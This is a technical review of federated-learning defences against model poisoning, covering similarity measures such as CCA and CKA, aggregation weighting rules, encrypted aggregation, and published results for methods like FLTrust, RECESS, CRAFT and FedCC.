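*Efficient Distribution Similarity Identification in Clustered Federated Learning via Principal Angles* (Vahidian, Morafah and colleagues, 2022) compares clients by their training data rather than their networks. In its method, PACFL, each client puts its training inputs into a matrix, one input per column, and computes the matrix's leading left singular vectors. The client sends two to five of these vectors to the server before training begins. The server measures the distance between every pair of clients by the angles between their vectors, merges the closest clients into clusters until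 the remaining distances exceed a threshold, and trains a separate model for each cluster.

Vahidian and colleagues compared four image datasets, using two singular vectors for each, to show that the angles reflect differences in data. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles, SVHN photographs of house numbers, Fashion-MNIST greyscale pictures of clothing, and USPS handwritten digits.

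| Pair of datasets | Smallest principal angle | Sum of angles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 6.13° | 12.3° |
| USPS and Fashion-MNIST | 43.36° | 86.7° |
| SVHN and Fashion-MNIST | 43.42° | 86.8° |
| CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST | 45.79° | 91.6° |
| SVHN and USPS | 64.86° | 129.7° |
| CIFAR-10 and USPS | 66.26° | 132.5° |

Vahidian and colleagues conclude that the angles capture the similarity of the datasets accurately. That depends on what similarity means. SVHN and USPS both contain digits, yet they are 65° apart, while house numbers are only 6° from animals and vehicles. The angles seem to follow what the images look like more than what they depict. (The last column is also odd. In every row it is twice the smallest angle, to within rounding, so both angles would have to be equal in all six pairs. That would be a strange coincidence, and the column probably adds no information.)

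PACFL does not use labels to calculate the angles. Pramanik, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FEDDAG* that it can therefore group clients wrongly when they label the same kind of input differently. A malicious client that flips its labels is an extreme case, because its inputs, and therefore its angles, stay the same.

Using only the smallest angle also ignores every canonical correlation after the first. Client B in the earlier example had correlations of 1 and 0.6 with the reference, which are angles of 0° and 53°, so by this measure it is identical to the reference. Vahidian and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend the sum of the angles as more rigorous, but their formula pairs vectors by rank and adds the angles between them. If two clients have the same two directions in opposite order of strength, their subspaces are identical, but the formula gives 180°.

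The smallest angle has nevertheless remained in use:

- Isaksson, Cöster and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks*, use it to form initial clusters of base stations, then revise the clusters during training.
- *Rethinking Model Aggregation for Federated Learning with Domain Skew* (2026) also computes it once before training, but each client divides its singular vectors among its classes in proportion to their size.
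- Pramanik and colleagues compute it separately for each class, set it to 90° if only one of the two clients has the class, and combine the result with the similarity of the clients' gradients.

On CIFAR-10 with label and quantity skew, Pramanik and colleagues' system reached 94.53% accuracy, compared with 90.45% for PACFL. Their system also shares features between clusters, so its better similarity measure may account for only part of the gain.

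The singular vectors also reveal some information about a client's data. Vahidian and colleagues argue that nobody can reconstruct the data from two to five vectors out of roughly 500. Isaksson and colleagues keep enough vectors to explain 80% of the variance, which takes 56 for their wireless data, and accept that these leak information about the client's distribution.

A more basic problem with using data subspaces for defence is that each client computes its own vectors, and nothing ties them to the update it sends later. A malicious client can submit vectors from ordinary data, join a cluster and then poison that cluster's model.

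### The layer

In all three of Lee and colleagues' tests (two on images and one on film reviews), the layers near the input stayed similar across clients even though the clients exchanged nothing during 1,000 steps of training. The layers near the output drifted apart. Clients in an ordinary round train for far fewer steps between averages, only 10 in Lee and colleagues' federated runs, so they should drift less, but probably in the same layers.

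Unfortunately, the later layers are also the only ones where shuffled labels had a detectable effect in Morcos and colleagues' experiment. If the server compares an early layer, honest clients will agree closely, but a client with false labels may match them just as closely. If it compares a late layer, both the attacker and an honest client with unusual data will stand out.

Defences tend to choose the late layers anyway. FedCC, for example, uses CKA on penultimate-layer representations, as *PenTiDef* (2026) lists in its comparison of defences. (The penultimate layer is the last one before the class scores.)

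The server could also compare several layers. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving and Poisoning-Robust Federated Learning for Industrial IoT*, tested this with the cosine similarity of updates. (They are not the Yin and Chen who analysed the coordinate-wise median.) They trained on Fashion-MNIST with 20 clients, four of them malicious. Removing the multi-layer check lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points when the attackers sent random noise, 3.0 when they scaled up their updates and 5.7 when they flipped the signs. It is unknown whether CCA would benefit as much, but an attacker would at least have to imitate honest clients in more layers.

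### The reference

The easiest reference to obtain is the global model from the start of the round, because the server already has it. *Dual Defense*, by Xu, Gao and colleagues, uses this reference in a system called DDFed, but compares last-layer weights by cosine similarity. With this reference, a client that returns the global model unchanged gets a perfect score, while one that learns a lot from unusual data gets a low score. If an earlier attack has already damaged the global model, the clients that repair it will look like outliers.

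The server can instead compare clients with one another. This needs no reference model, but it assumes that most clients are honest, and even then averaging each client's similarities can fail. Suppose three of ten clients collude and send identical models, which have a similarity of 1 with one another and 0.6 with the honest clients' models. The honest clients' models have a similarity of only 0.7 with one another because they are trained on different data. An honest client's average similarity to the other nine is (6 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.6)/9 = 0.67, while a colluder's is higher, at (2 × 1 + 7 × 0.6)/9 = 0.69. Using the median fixes the problem in this example, since the median similarity is 0.7 for honest clients and 0.6 for colluders.

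A third option is for the server to train its own reference model each round, starting from the same global model, on a small dataset that it trusts. Attackers can't directly alter this reference, but the server has to collect and label the data and do about as much training as one client. The dataset also defines what counts as normal, so if it lacks some rare class, an honest client that holds mostly that class may score badly. The server often can't get a representative dataset, and if it could, it might not need federated learning.

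### What the computation costs

To score one client, the server runs the probe set through the client's model and then computes the canonical correlations. Let $n$ be the number of probe inputs, $p$ the number of neurons in the layer, and $F$ the number of multiplications that the network needs for one input. The first part takes $nF$ multiplications. Finding an orthonormal basis takes about $2np^2$, and multiplying it by the reference's basis takes another $np^2$. The singular values add little when $n$ is much larger than $p$. Therefore

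$$\frac{\text{cost of CCA}}{\text{cost of the forward pass}} \approx \frac{3np^2}{nF} = \frac{3p^2}{F}$$

ResNet20 needs about 41 million multiplications per CIFAR-10 image, and its penultimate layer has 64 neurons. At twenty images per neuron, the probe set has 1,280 images. The forward pass on this set takes about 52 billion multiplications, and CCA takes about 16 million, or 0.03% as many. Comparing another narrow layer adds little computation, since the same forward pass produces the activations of every layer.

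By this estimate, scoring a client takes more multiplications than the client's own training in Lee and colleagues' setup, where each client processes 320 images per round. Training on an image takes about three times as many multiplications as a forward pass, so a client performs 39 billion per round. Scoring 128 clients takes the server 6.7 trillion, which a modern graphics processor should finish in seconds. Comparing all 8,128 pairs of clients instead of using one reference adds about 43 billion multiplications for the products of the bases, less than the forward pass for one more client.

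CCA takes as much compute as the forward pass when a layer has about 3,700 neurons. Wide layers also need large probe sets. Without pooling, ResNet20's last convolutional layer produces 4,096 values per image, so at twenty images per value, the probe set would need about 82,000 images, more than CIFAR-10 contains. A server can avoid this by pooling the values or, as Lee and colleagues did, keeping only a few directions.

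Chen and colleagues found that CCA needed much more time and memory in practice. For 100 clients' models, CCA took 1,930 seconds and 4.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, CKA took 93 seconds, and comparing filter atoms took 0.016 seconds. Their formula for CCA's computation includes a term that grows with the square of the number of probe inputs, whereas the amount of computation estimated above grows linearly. They also worked with whole convolutional layers. The time and memory CCA needs evidently depend considerably on the implementation.

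### When the server cannot see individual updates

The server must be able to see each client's model to make these comparisons. Many federated systems prevent this because updates can reveal private data. Attackers have used updates to find out whether a particular record was in the training set and to reconstruct training examples (Yin et al., 2026).

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates without learning any single one. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose two clients have the updates 0.9 and 1.1, and their secret number is 37.2. They send 38.1 and −36.1. The server learns nothing useful from either number alone, but the sum is still 2.0.

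Under secure aggregation, the server has no individual client model to run the probe set through. It couldn't apply the resulting weights either, because the random numbers that hide two clients' updates cancel only if it gives both clients the same weight. *Preserving Privacy and Security in Federated Learning* (Nguyen and Thai, 2022) notes that hiding updates often conflicts with detecting poisoned ones. For the same reason, Isaksson and colleagues consider secure aggregation incompatible with clustering methods that need gradients at the server.

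Homomorphic encryption offers a partial way out. It allows the server to add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Cosine similarity suits this well, because once both vectors have length 1, their cosine is just a sum of products. DDFed works roughly as follows:

1. Each client scales its last-layer weights to length 1 and encrypts them, along with its full model.
2. The server adds some noise, to limit what the scores reveal, and computes each client's encrypted similarity to the previous global model.
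3. The clients, who hold the decryption key, decrypt the scores and vote on which clients look benign.
4. The server averages the encrypted models of the clients that a majority accepts.

Xu and colleagues report that this adds about 2 seconds to a 10-second training round. Yin and colleagues built a similar system that checks several layers and measured the time per round on Fashion-MNIST, photographs of industrial products (MVTec AD) and jet-engine sensor readings (C-MAPSS). DualDefense in the table appears to be DDFed.

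| Method | Fashion-MNIST | MVTec AD | C-MAPSS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg, no defence | 21.77 s | 54.22 s | 10.17 s |
| Cosine similarity, unencrypted | 22.24 s | 55.13 s | 10.67 s |
| DualDefense | 25.33 s | 60.78 s | 10.51 s |
| Yin and colleagues (2026) | 25.57 s | 61.34 s | 10.60 s |

Yin and colleagues' encrypted system is 17%, 13% and 4% slower than FedAvg. On C-MAPSS, the unencrypted defence took longer than both encrypted ones, so differences of a tenth of a second there are probably noise. Yin and colleagues did not separately measure communication, memory or how the overhead grows with the number of clients, although encrypted numbers take much more space than plain ones. *PenTiDef* still describes fully homomorphic encryption as impractical for real-time federated learning.

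These schemes also change who must be trusted. In DDFed, the clients scale their own vectors, so unless the length is checked, a client can double its score by sending a vector of length 2. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (2025) checks the length and computes the cosine under encryption. It repairs ShieldFL, an earlier encrypted defence that was found to leak private information, and splits the work between two servers. Xu and colleagues object that designs requiring two servers that don't collude are impractical. But in their own design the clients hold the key, so a single client colluding with the server could expose everyone's updates. Yin and colleagues list collusion between clients and the server among the cases they have not analysed.

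A server can also weight clients' updates without decrypting each one. *FheFL* (Rahulamathavan, Herath and colleagues, 2023) aggregates encrypted updates according to each user's "non-poisoning rate".

CCA is much harder to compute under encryption than cosine similarity. The server would have to run the probe set through an encrypted network, whose activation functions are usually not sums and products. It would then need divisions and square roots to build the orthonormal bases, and an iterative procedure to find the singular values. Homomorphic encryption can only approximate these operations, and doing so takes a lot of computation.

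Once the bases exist, mean squared CCA requires only sums and products, so each client could run the probe set through its own model, compute its basis and send it encrypted. For ResNet20's penultimate layer and 1,280 inputs, the basis has 81,920 numbers, which adds 30% to the 272,762 parameters the client already sends. But a malicious client could compute the basis from the untouched global model and send it with a poisoned update.

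Nguyen and Thai's system addresses this sort of cheating with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client prove that its update passes a test without revealing the update. For CCA, the proof would have to cover the client's entire forward pass over the probe set, which takes 52 billion multiplications even for a network as small as ResNet20.

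## Turning similarity scores into aggregation weights

Once the server has a similarity score for each client, it must decide how much weight to give each client's update. If the weight falls steeply as similarity drops, a poisoned client has almost no influence, but the same may happen to an honest client with unusual data. Reducing the weight more gradually keeps the honest client's contribution but leaves the attacker some influence.

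No published defence appears to set its weights by CCA. *Development and evaluation of global aggregation methods in federated learning*, a master's thesis proposal from Linköping University, comes close. It would use CKA to give more weight to clients with similar representations, and would set the weights separately for each layer because early layers should be more alike. The proposal aims to handle differences between medical scanners, protocols and annotations, and does not consider attackers. *Similarity Weighted Aggregation with Global Differential Privacy for Federated Brain Lesion Segmentation* (2026) also uses similarity weights without considering attackers, but bases them on the distance between updates.

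### One round as an algorithm

The algorithm below is an illustration that combines parts of published methods, and it has no published results as a whole. It covers one round, from the clients' models to the new global model.

```
Input: global model w, client models w_1 ... w_K,
       trusted data D, probe set P, floor τ, number of directions m

r   ← copy of w after training on D            (reference model)
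L   ← length of (r − w)                        (length limit)
X_r ← penultimate-layer activations of r on P

for each client k:
    Δ_k ← w_k − w
    if Δ_k is longer than L, shorten it to length L
    X_k ← penultimate-layer activations of (w + Δ_k) on P
    s_k ← mean CCA between the top m directions of X_k and of X_r
    v_k ← max(0, s_k − τ)

if every v_k is 0, keep w and end the round
a_k ← v_k / (v_1 + ... + v_K)                  (aggregation weights)
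w   ← w + a_1 Δ_1 + ... + a_K Δ_K
```

The reference model and the length limit come from *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), a defence that scores updates by cosine similarity. Keeping a fixed number of directions follows Lee and colleagues' comparison of layers across clients.

The server shortens each update before scoring it because a network's activations don't change in proportion to its parameters. If the server scored first, an attacker could in principle send a model that looks harmless at full length but does damage once the server has shortened the update.

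The weights $a_k$ replace FedAvg's $n_k/n$, so they no longer depend on dataset size. A server could multiply each $v_k$ by $n_k$ to restore that dependence, but a malicious client could then increase its weight by overstating how much data it has.

### Weight rules on five clients

The line that computes $v_k$ is only one way of turning scores into weights. Suppose five clients have the scores 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40. The first four are honest, and the fourth scores lower because it holds rare classes. The fifth is poisoned. Three simple rules are:

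$$a_k = \frac{s_k}{\sum_j s_j} \qquad\quad a_k = \frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}} \qquad\quad a_k = \frac{\max(0,\, s_k - \tau)}{\sum_j \max(0,\, s_j - \tau)}$$

One rule makes each client's weight proportional to its similarity score. A second applies a softmax to the scores, with a temperature $T$ that sets how strongly the weights concentrate on high-scoring clients. A third subtracts a floor $\tau$ from each score and sets negative results to zero.

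| Client | Score | Proportional | Softmax, T = 1 | Softmax, T = 0.1 | Floor of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 0.95 | 24.5% | 23.3% | 39.8% | 30.4% |
| Honest | 0.93 | 24.0% | 22.9% | 32.6% | 29.1% |
| Honest | 0.90 | 23.2% | 22.2% | 24.2% | 27.0% |
| Honest, rare classes | 0.70 | 18.0% | 18.2% | 3.3% | 13.5% |
| Poisoned | 0.40 | 10.3% | 13.5% | 0.16% | 0% |

Proportional weights cut the poisoned client's share from 20% in a plain average to about 10%. A softmax at temperature 1 cuts it less, because scores between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1, so no client can get more than $e \approx 2.7$ times the weight of another.

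At temperature 0.1, the softmax almost removes the poisoned client but cuts the rare-class client's weight to 3.3%. The ratio between two clients' weights is $e^{(s_j - s_k)/T}$, so it depends only on the gap between their scores. The rare-class client scores 0.25 below the top client and so gets about one-twelfth of its weight. The softmax also exaggerates small differences, giving the client at 0.95 1.6 times the weight of the client at 0.90, though their scores may differ only by chance.

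The floor gives the best result here because 0.5 happens to lie between the scores of the rare-class client and the poisoned one. A real server can't distinguish such clients in advance, so it has to choose the floor from the scores that honest clients usually get. The floor also has to be above the score of an unrelated network. With 64 neurons and 128 probe inputs, that score is 0.64 by mean CCA, so a floor of 0.5 would let through a client whose activations are pure noise.

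### Why a small weight does not bound the harm

A client moves the global model by its weight times the length of its update, so it can make up for any weight above zero, however small, by sending a longer update, as in the −59 example. If the poisoned client's score stays the same, it can regain the influence it would have under equal weights with an update about 1.9 times as long (0.2/0.103) under the proportional rule, or about 123 times as long under the softmax at temperature 0.1.

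A client can often enlarge its update without changing its similarity score. Cosine similarity ignores the update's length. CCA on the penultimate layer does respond when a client scales up its update to earlier layers, but the output layer comes later and doesn't affect the score, so the client can make that part of its update arbitrarily large.

A length limit restores a bound. Suppose no update is longer than $L$ after shortening, and let $a_M$ be the total weight of the malicious clients. Let $g_H$ be the average of the honest updates, with their weights scaled up to sum to 1. The server's aggregate is then

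$$g = (1 - a_M)\, g_H + \sum_{k \in M} a_k \Delta_k$$

Subtracting $g_H$ from both sides leaves only the malicious clients' terms:

$$g - g_H = \sum_{k \in M} a_k (\Delta_k - g_H)$$

Each $\Delta_k$ has length at most $L$, and so does $g_H$, because an average of vectors can't be longer than the longest of them. Each difference therefore has length at most $2L$, which gives

$$\lVert g - g_H \rVert \le 2\, a_M L$$

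In the example, when updates are shortened to length at most $L$, the poisoned client can shift a plain average by at most $0.4L$. Weighting by similarity lowers this limit to $0.21L$ under the proportional rule and $0.0033L$ under the softmax at temperature 0.1.

The bound covers only a single round, but an attacker can push in the same direction in every round. It also measures the distance to the *weighted* honest average, in which the softmax gives the rare-class client almost no weight, so a rule can have a good bound and still lose accuracy on the rare classes.

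Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with one part missing. They trained a digit classifier on MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and gave the clients different mixes of digits. They used three attacks. The scaling attack multiplies each malicious update by 100 to plant a backdoor by model replacement. The other two are designed to raise the classifier's error, and the adaptive one is tailored to FLTrust.

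| Version of FLTrust | No attack | Trim attack | Scaling attack | Adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Shortens long updates only | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Leaves lengths unchanged | 5% | 8% | 94% | 6% |
| Keeps negative scores | 28% | 90% | 94% | 90% |

Without limiting the length of updates, FLTrust withstood the trim and adaptive attacks well, but the scaling attack raised the test error to 94%, worse than guessing among ten digits. Only 8% of the images carrying the trigger received the attacker's label, but this doesn't show that the defence worked, because the model itself no longer did. Shortening long updates was enough to prevent this failure.

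### A trusted direction and a fixed length

FLTrust compares updates directly, so it needs no probe set. Its reference is the update $g_0$ that the server gets by training on its own trusted data, 100 examples by default. Client $k$'s trust score is the cosine similarity between its update and $g_0$, with negative values set to zero. The server then rescales every client's update to the length of $g_0$ and averages:

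$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j t_j} \sum_k t_k\, \frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\, \Delta_k \qquad\quad t_k = \max(0, \cos(\Delta_k, g_0))$$

Rescaling also lengthens short updates. Cao and colleagues reason that short updates are more likely to come from honest clients, so lengthening them reduces the influence of poisoned ones.

The FLTrust experiments used six datasets, with a fifth of the clients malicious. On CIFAR-10 with no attack, the error was 16% for FedAvg and 18% for FLTrust. FLTrust's error rose to 20% at worst, under the trim attack and an adaptive attack. In the adaptive attack, the attacker knows the aggregation rule and every client's update, and searches for the directions that will move the weighted average the most. The trim and adaptive attacks raised the error of FedAvg to 81% and 90%, and that of the coordinate-wise median to 75% and 82%. The scaling attack's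 backdoor succeeded on every triggered CIFAR-10 image under FedAvg, on 96% under the median and on 2% under FLTrust.

The clients' updates still made the model more accurate. On the unevenly divided MNIST data, a model that the server trained on its 100 examples alone had an error of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

FLTrust's performance depends on its trusted data. When Cao and colleagues drew 40% of that data from a single class of CIFAR-10, instead of the balanced 10%, the adaptive attack raised the error to 27%. With 60% from one class, the error under attack was 68%. With 80%, FLTrust had an error of 90% even without an attack, so the defence itself prevented the model from learning. They also prove that the final model stays within a bounded distance of the best one for any number of malicious clients, but the proof assumes that all clients' data and the trusted data come from one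 distribution. It also assumes a strongly convex loss, which is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and neural networks don't have such a loss.

A server can use the same length control with CCA, but it can't use zero as the cutoff. A negative cosine means that a client is pushing against the trusted direction, so zero is a natural cutoff for cosine scores, and keeping the negative scores ruined the model in the table above. Canonical correlations are never negative, so a cutoff at zero would exclude no clients, and the server has to find a minimum score by experiment.

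### Trust over many rounds

A score from one round can be low by accident. RECESS, the defence that Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe in *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning*, builds up trust over several rounds and needs no trusted data. Each client's reference is its own earlier behaviour:

1. The server takes the client's last update, scales it to length 1 and turns it slightly, by about 18 degrees in the main tests.
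2. It sends this back as though it were the round's global update, and the client trains on from there.
3. If the client's next update points against the test update (a negative cosine), the client loses trust. A client with a run of good rounds, for example ten, can gain some back.
4. The server averages the updates with softmax weights, $e^{t_k}/\sum_j e^{t_j}$, where $t_k$ is the client's trust. It excludes any client whose trust has fallen to zero.

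The idea is that an honest client's updates consistently move the model towards fitting its own data, however unusual, while an attacker's updates change direction erratically if it computes them from other clients' updates.

All clients start with a trust of 1, and the softmax has no temperature, so the weights are as flat as in the T = 1 column of the five-client table. In the CIFAR-10 tests, 10 of 50 clients were malicious. If their trust had fallen almost to zero while the others stayed at 1, they would together hold 8.4% of the weight, down from 20% at the start. Most of the protection must therefore come from the exclusion.

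RECESS did well against attacks designed to lower accuracy. FedAvg reached 66.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with no attack. When attackers knew the other clients' updates, RECESS never fell below 60.4% across five attacks, while FLTrust fell to 46.4% under the strongest attack.

Under the scaling attack, RECESS kept an accuracy of 63.1%, but the backdoor worked on every triggered image, as it did with FedAvg. This may be because only the sign of the cosine determines whether a client loses trust, so a client that pushes steadily towards the same backdoor keeps its trust, however large its updates. When Yan and colleagues replaced the weighted mean with a median, the backdoor's success rate fell to zero. The median also raised accuracy under label flipping from 44.2% to 61.5%.

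An attacker can also try to recognise the test updates and behave honestly when it receives one. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters divided by writer, such an attacker reduced accuracy to 34.6% when the server tested clients in 10 rounds. With 200 test rounds, accuracy was 80.1%, close to the 82.2% without an attack, but every test uses up a round of training.

Keeping a running trust score would also make a CCA defence more stable, since errors in individual rounds partly cancel out, but it would not help the rare-class client in the example. That client's score of 0.70 comes from its data, which stays the same from round to round. If the server deducts trust for low similarity to other models, the client loses a little trust every round. RECESS avoids this only because it compares the client with itself.

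### Weights inside a median

A server can also keep unequal weights but replace the mean. CRAFT, which Shome and Eiers (2026) introduce in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, does this with scores based on how each update compresses. Clients often compress their updates to save bandwidth, which loses some detail, and poisoned updates tend to lose detail differently from honest ones. CRAFT's server decompresses each update, normalises it, compresses it again and records five statistics about the result, such as the error and the compression ratio.

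The server treats the five statistics as a point for each client and finds the smallest circle (strictly, a ball in five dimensions) that is centred on one client and contains a majority of them. With $d$ as a client's distance from the centre, divided by the circle's radius, its trust in the main tests is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (2d)^4}$$

This falls steeply from 1 at the centre to 0.5 halfway to the edge, 0.06 at the edge and 0.004 at twice the radius. The tests had 25 clients, 16 of them honest, and the circle needs to contain only 13, so a few honest clients will usually be at or beyond the edge and get almost no trust.

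CRAFT then takes a weighted median of each parameter. It sorts the clients' values and picks the one at which the running total of their weights first reaches half of the total. If malicious clients hold less than half the weight, the result lies between the lowest and highest honest values, however extreme the malicious ones are, so CRAFT does not need to limit the length of the updates.

The weighted median has the same weakness as the plain median. Suppose the five clients from the earlier example send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 6 and −59 for one parameter, with the 6 coming from the rare-class client and the −59 from the poisoned one. With proportional weights, the weighted mean is −4.3, while the weighted median is 1.0. With the floor of 0.5, the poisoned client has no weight, and the weighted mean is a sensible 1.7. The weighted median is still 1.0, so the rare-class client's 13.5% share of the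 weight has no effect on that parameter.

Shome and Eiers tested CRAFT on three datasets against six attacks, none of them a backdoor, with 9 of the 25 clients malicious and the data divided evenly. CRAFT had the highest accuracy in 7 of the 18 combinations and was within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the others. DnC, which removes updates that stand out along suspicious directions, was best in 8, but it needs to know roughly how many clients are malicious, whereas CRAFT assumes only that they are a minority.

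In a smaller test with label skew on CIFAR-10, the attackers' combined weight stayed below 2%, compared with 36% in a plain average. Under one of the two attacks, their weight rose from 0.28% to 1.21% as alpha fell from 1.0 to 0.3, because honest clients spread out and the majority circle grew. Shome and Eiers regard strong skew as outside the method's intended range. They do not report how much weight honest clients with rare classes kept, which would matter just as much.

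### Soft weights or outright exclusion

The simplest alternative to these graded rules is to drop every client whose similarity score is below a cut-off and average the rest equally. With a cut-off of 0.5, the four honest clients in the example get 25% each. The rare-class client gets more weight than under any of the graded rules, because every client above the cut-off counts equally.

Under exclusion, a small error in a client's score can change its weight sharply if the score is near the cut-off. A drop from 0.52 to 0.48 reduces the weight from 25% to zero. Under the floor rule, the same drop reduces it from 1.5% to zero, so small errors matter much less, but a client just above the floor has little influence to begin with.

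Exclusion also gives full weight to an attacker that passes the cutoff. If the poisoned client raises its score to 0.70, it gets a 20% share under exclusion, 11.9% under the floor rule and 3.2% under the softmax at temperature 0.1. The rare-class client also scores 0.70, so it gets the same weight as the attacker under every rule, and only a better similarity measure could distinguish them.

Shome and Eiers favour graded trust when honest and malicious clients overlap, so that an uncertain score doesn't force a yes-or-no decision. This is reasonable, but none of the tests above applies both kinds of rule to the same scores, so the size of the advantage is unknown. In practice, the methods mix graded weights with exclusion. FLTrust gives zero weight to updates that oppose the server's, and RECESS removes clients that have lost all their trust. CRAFT's weights never quite reach zero, and it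 relies on the median instead of exclusion.

Exclusion can also apply to individual layers. In *FedCKA* (2026), a method for adapting driving systems to local conditions, each client computes the CKA between its trained layers and those of the previous global model to decide which layers to send and which to keep local. (The Linköping proposal uses the same name for a different method.) In a defence, the server would have to make that decision, since a malicious client would send every layer.

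## Published defences based on representation similarity and their results

No published defence appears to set its aggregation weights by CCA, SVCCA or PWCCA. Lee and colleagues ran SVCCA on the models of federated clients, but only to study which layers diverge. FedCCA, presented at the AISTATS conference in 2026, computes CCA over data held by several owners and does not address poisoning, although its name suggests a defence of this kind.

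The published defences compare clients by CKA, by maximum mean discrepancy, by how much their activations have changed, or by how well an autoencoder can reproduce those activations. None of them tests CCA, but they do test an assumption that a CCA defence would share, that poisoned clients have visibly different representations from honest ones. The results conflict on the direction of the difference.

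### CKA between weight matrices

Jeong, Son and colleagues (2022), in *FedCC*, weight clients by CKA. The paper's versions state different headline gains, and all figures below come from the fourth. It says that FedCC compares "penultimate layer representations", which suggests activations, but the algorithm takes the layer's weights. The server therefore needs no probe set. One round works as follows:

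1. The server takes the weight matrix of the second-to-last layer from the global model and from each client's model.
2. It computes the CKA between each client's matrix and the global model's. It uses a radial basis function kernel, which judges how alike two rows are by the distance between them instead of their dot product.
3. It splits the scores into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering method, and trusts the larger group. This assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious.
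4. For the second-to-last layer, it averages only the trusted clients, with weights based on their CKA scores.
5. For every other layer, it averages all clients, again with weights based on CKA.

When each row holds one neuron's incoming weights, a high score means that these weights still relate to one another across neurons as they did in the global model. The score measures only the layer being compared.

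Jeong and colleagues describe FedCC as soft weighting without outright rejection. This is accurate for most layers, but in the second-to-last layer a client outside the trusted group gets no weight. In the other layers, a malicious client can keep considerable influence. If nine honest clients each score 0.95, an attacker scores 0.50, and the server divides each score by the total, the attacker's weight is 5.5%, compared with 10% in a plain average. FedCC does not limit the length of updates, so the attacker can make up the difference by sending a longer one.

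Besides being a majority, the honest clients have to form a single cluster for the clustering to work. Jeong and colleagues state this second condition as an assumption and call it mild. Suppose seven honest clients with uneven data score 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.80, 0.78 and 0.75, and three malicious clients all score 0.79. K-means puts the four highest scores in one group and the other six in another. The server trusts the group of six, and the attackers' share of the second-to-last layer rises from 30% to 50%.

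### How well FedCC withstood attacks

The main tests trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with ten clients that all took part in every round. For the non-IID runs, Jeong and colleagues set alpha to 0.2, which they call moderate heterogeneity in one place and highly non-IID in another. The server used plain FedAvg for the first 30 rounds, then switched to the defence being tested.

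There were four attacks:

- Fang-Krum is an untargeted attack built to defeat Krum. Three malicious clients send the same model, pushed as far against the direction of training as Krum will still accept.
- Fang-Med is built to defeat the median. At each parameter, three malicious clients send values just beyond the most extreme honest ones, on the side that opposes training.
- In the targeted attack, one malicious client trains on a single mislabelled image and enlarges its update.
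- In the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), four malicious clients each plant a part of the trigger.

The table shows accuracy on non-IID CIFAR-10. Multi-Krum averages several of the updates that Krum ranks best. Jeong and colleagues ran FLTrust without its trusted data and used the previous global model as the reference, so the FLTrust column shows a weakened version of the method.

| Attack | FedAvg | Median | Multi-Krum | FLTrust, no trusted data | FLARE | FedCC |
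| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fang-Krum | 33.7% | 35.7% | 20.5% | 41.9% | 17.0% | 52.1% |
| Fang-Med | 10.0% | 40.2% | 45.4% | 10.0% | 14.6% | 47.9% |
| One mislabelled image | 36.2% | 49.0% | 30.7% | 44.1% | 10.2% | 51.6% |
| DBA | 38.6% | 44.5% | 7.1% | 51.5% | 38.7% | 52.3% |

FedCC has the highest accuracy in every row, but its lead over the next-best method ranges from 0.8 to 10.2 percentage points. With IID data, its lead on CIFAR-10 is at most 1.6 points. In another test with 100 clients, 30% of them malicious in each round, the server sampled 10, 30 or 50 clients per round. FedCC beat FedAvg, the median and FLARE in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset, attack and sample size. The exception was Fang-Krum on CIFAR-10 with 10 clients per round, where FedCC reached 20.5% and the median 22.6%.

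Under the Fang-Krum attack, FedCC's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 69.8% with IID data and 52.1% with non-IID data. None of the result tables includes a run without an attack, so these figures don't show how much of the gap comes from the skew alone, the attack, or FedCC giving honest clients too little weight.

The paper offers limited evidence for its claim that FedCC reduces attack confidence to zero in backdoor attacks. FedCC did bring the model's confidence in the wrong label close to zero for the mislabelled image, but that attack has no trigger and concerns a single image. DBA does have a trigger, but Jeong and colleagues omit the backdoor confidence for the non-IID runs because it fluctuated too much, and report only ordinary accuracy, which does not show whether the trigger worked.

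### The same defence with five measures

Jeong and colleagues also ran FedCC on CIFAR-10 with other similarity measures instead of kernel CKA. This is the closest published work to a controlled comparison of similarity measures in a defence, but it doesn't include CCA. They argue, as Kornblith and colleagues had for activations, that a measure shouldn't be invariant to invertible linear maps. CCA is invariant to them, so this argument rules it out before any test.

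| Measure | Fang-Med, IID | Fang-Med, non-IID | Attack on Multi-Krum, IID | Attack on Multi-Krum, non-IID | One image, IID | One image, non-IID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel CKA | 69.2% | 41.0% | 70.2% | 43.2% | 71.4% | 54.6% |
| Linear CKA | 10.0% | 13.1% | 64.1% | 39.6% | 71.0% | 49.5% |
| MMD | 63.4% | 40.9% | 69.7% | 32.3% | 70.9% | 50.5% |
| Cosine similarity | 68.8% | 33.9% | 68.8% | 10.0% | 69.8% | 53.7% |
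| Euclidean distance | 69.1% | 27.8% | 68.5% | 41.6% | 69.2% | 52.2% |

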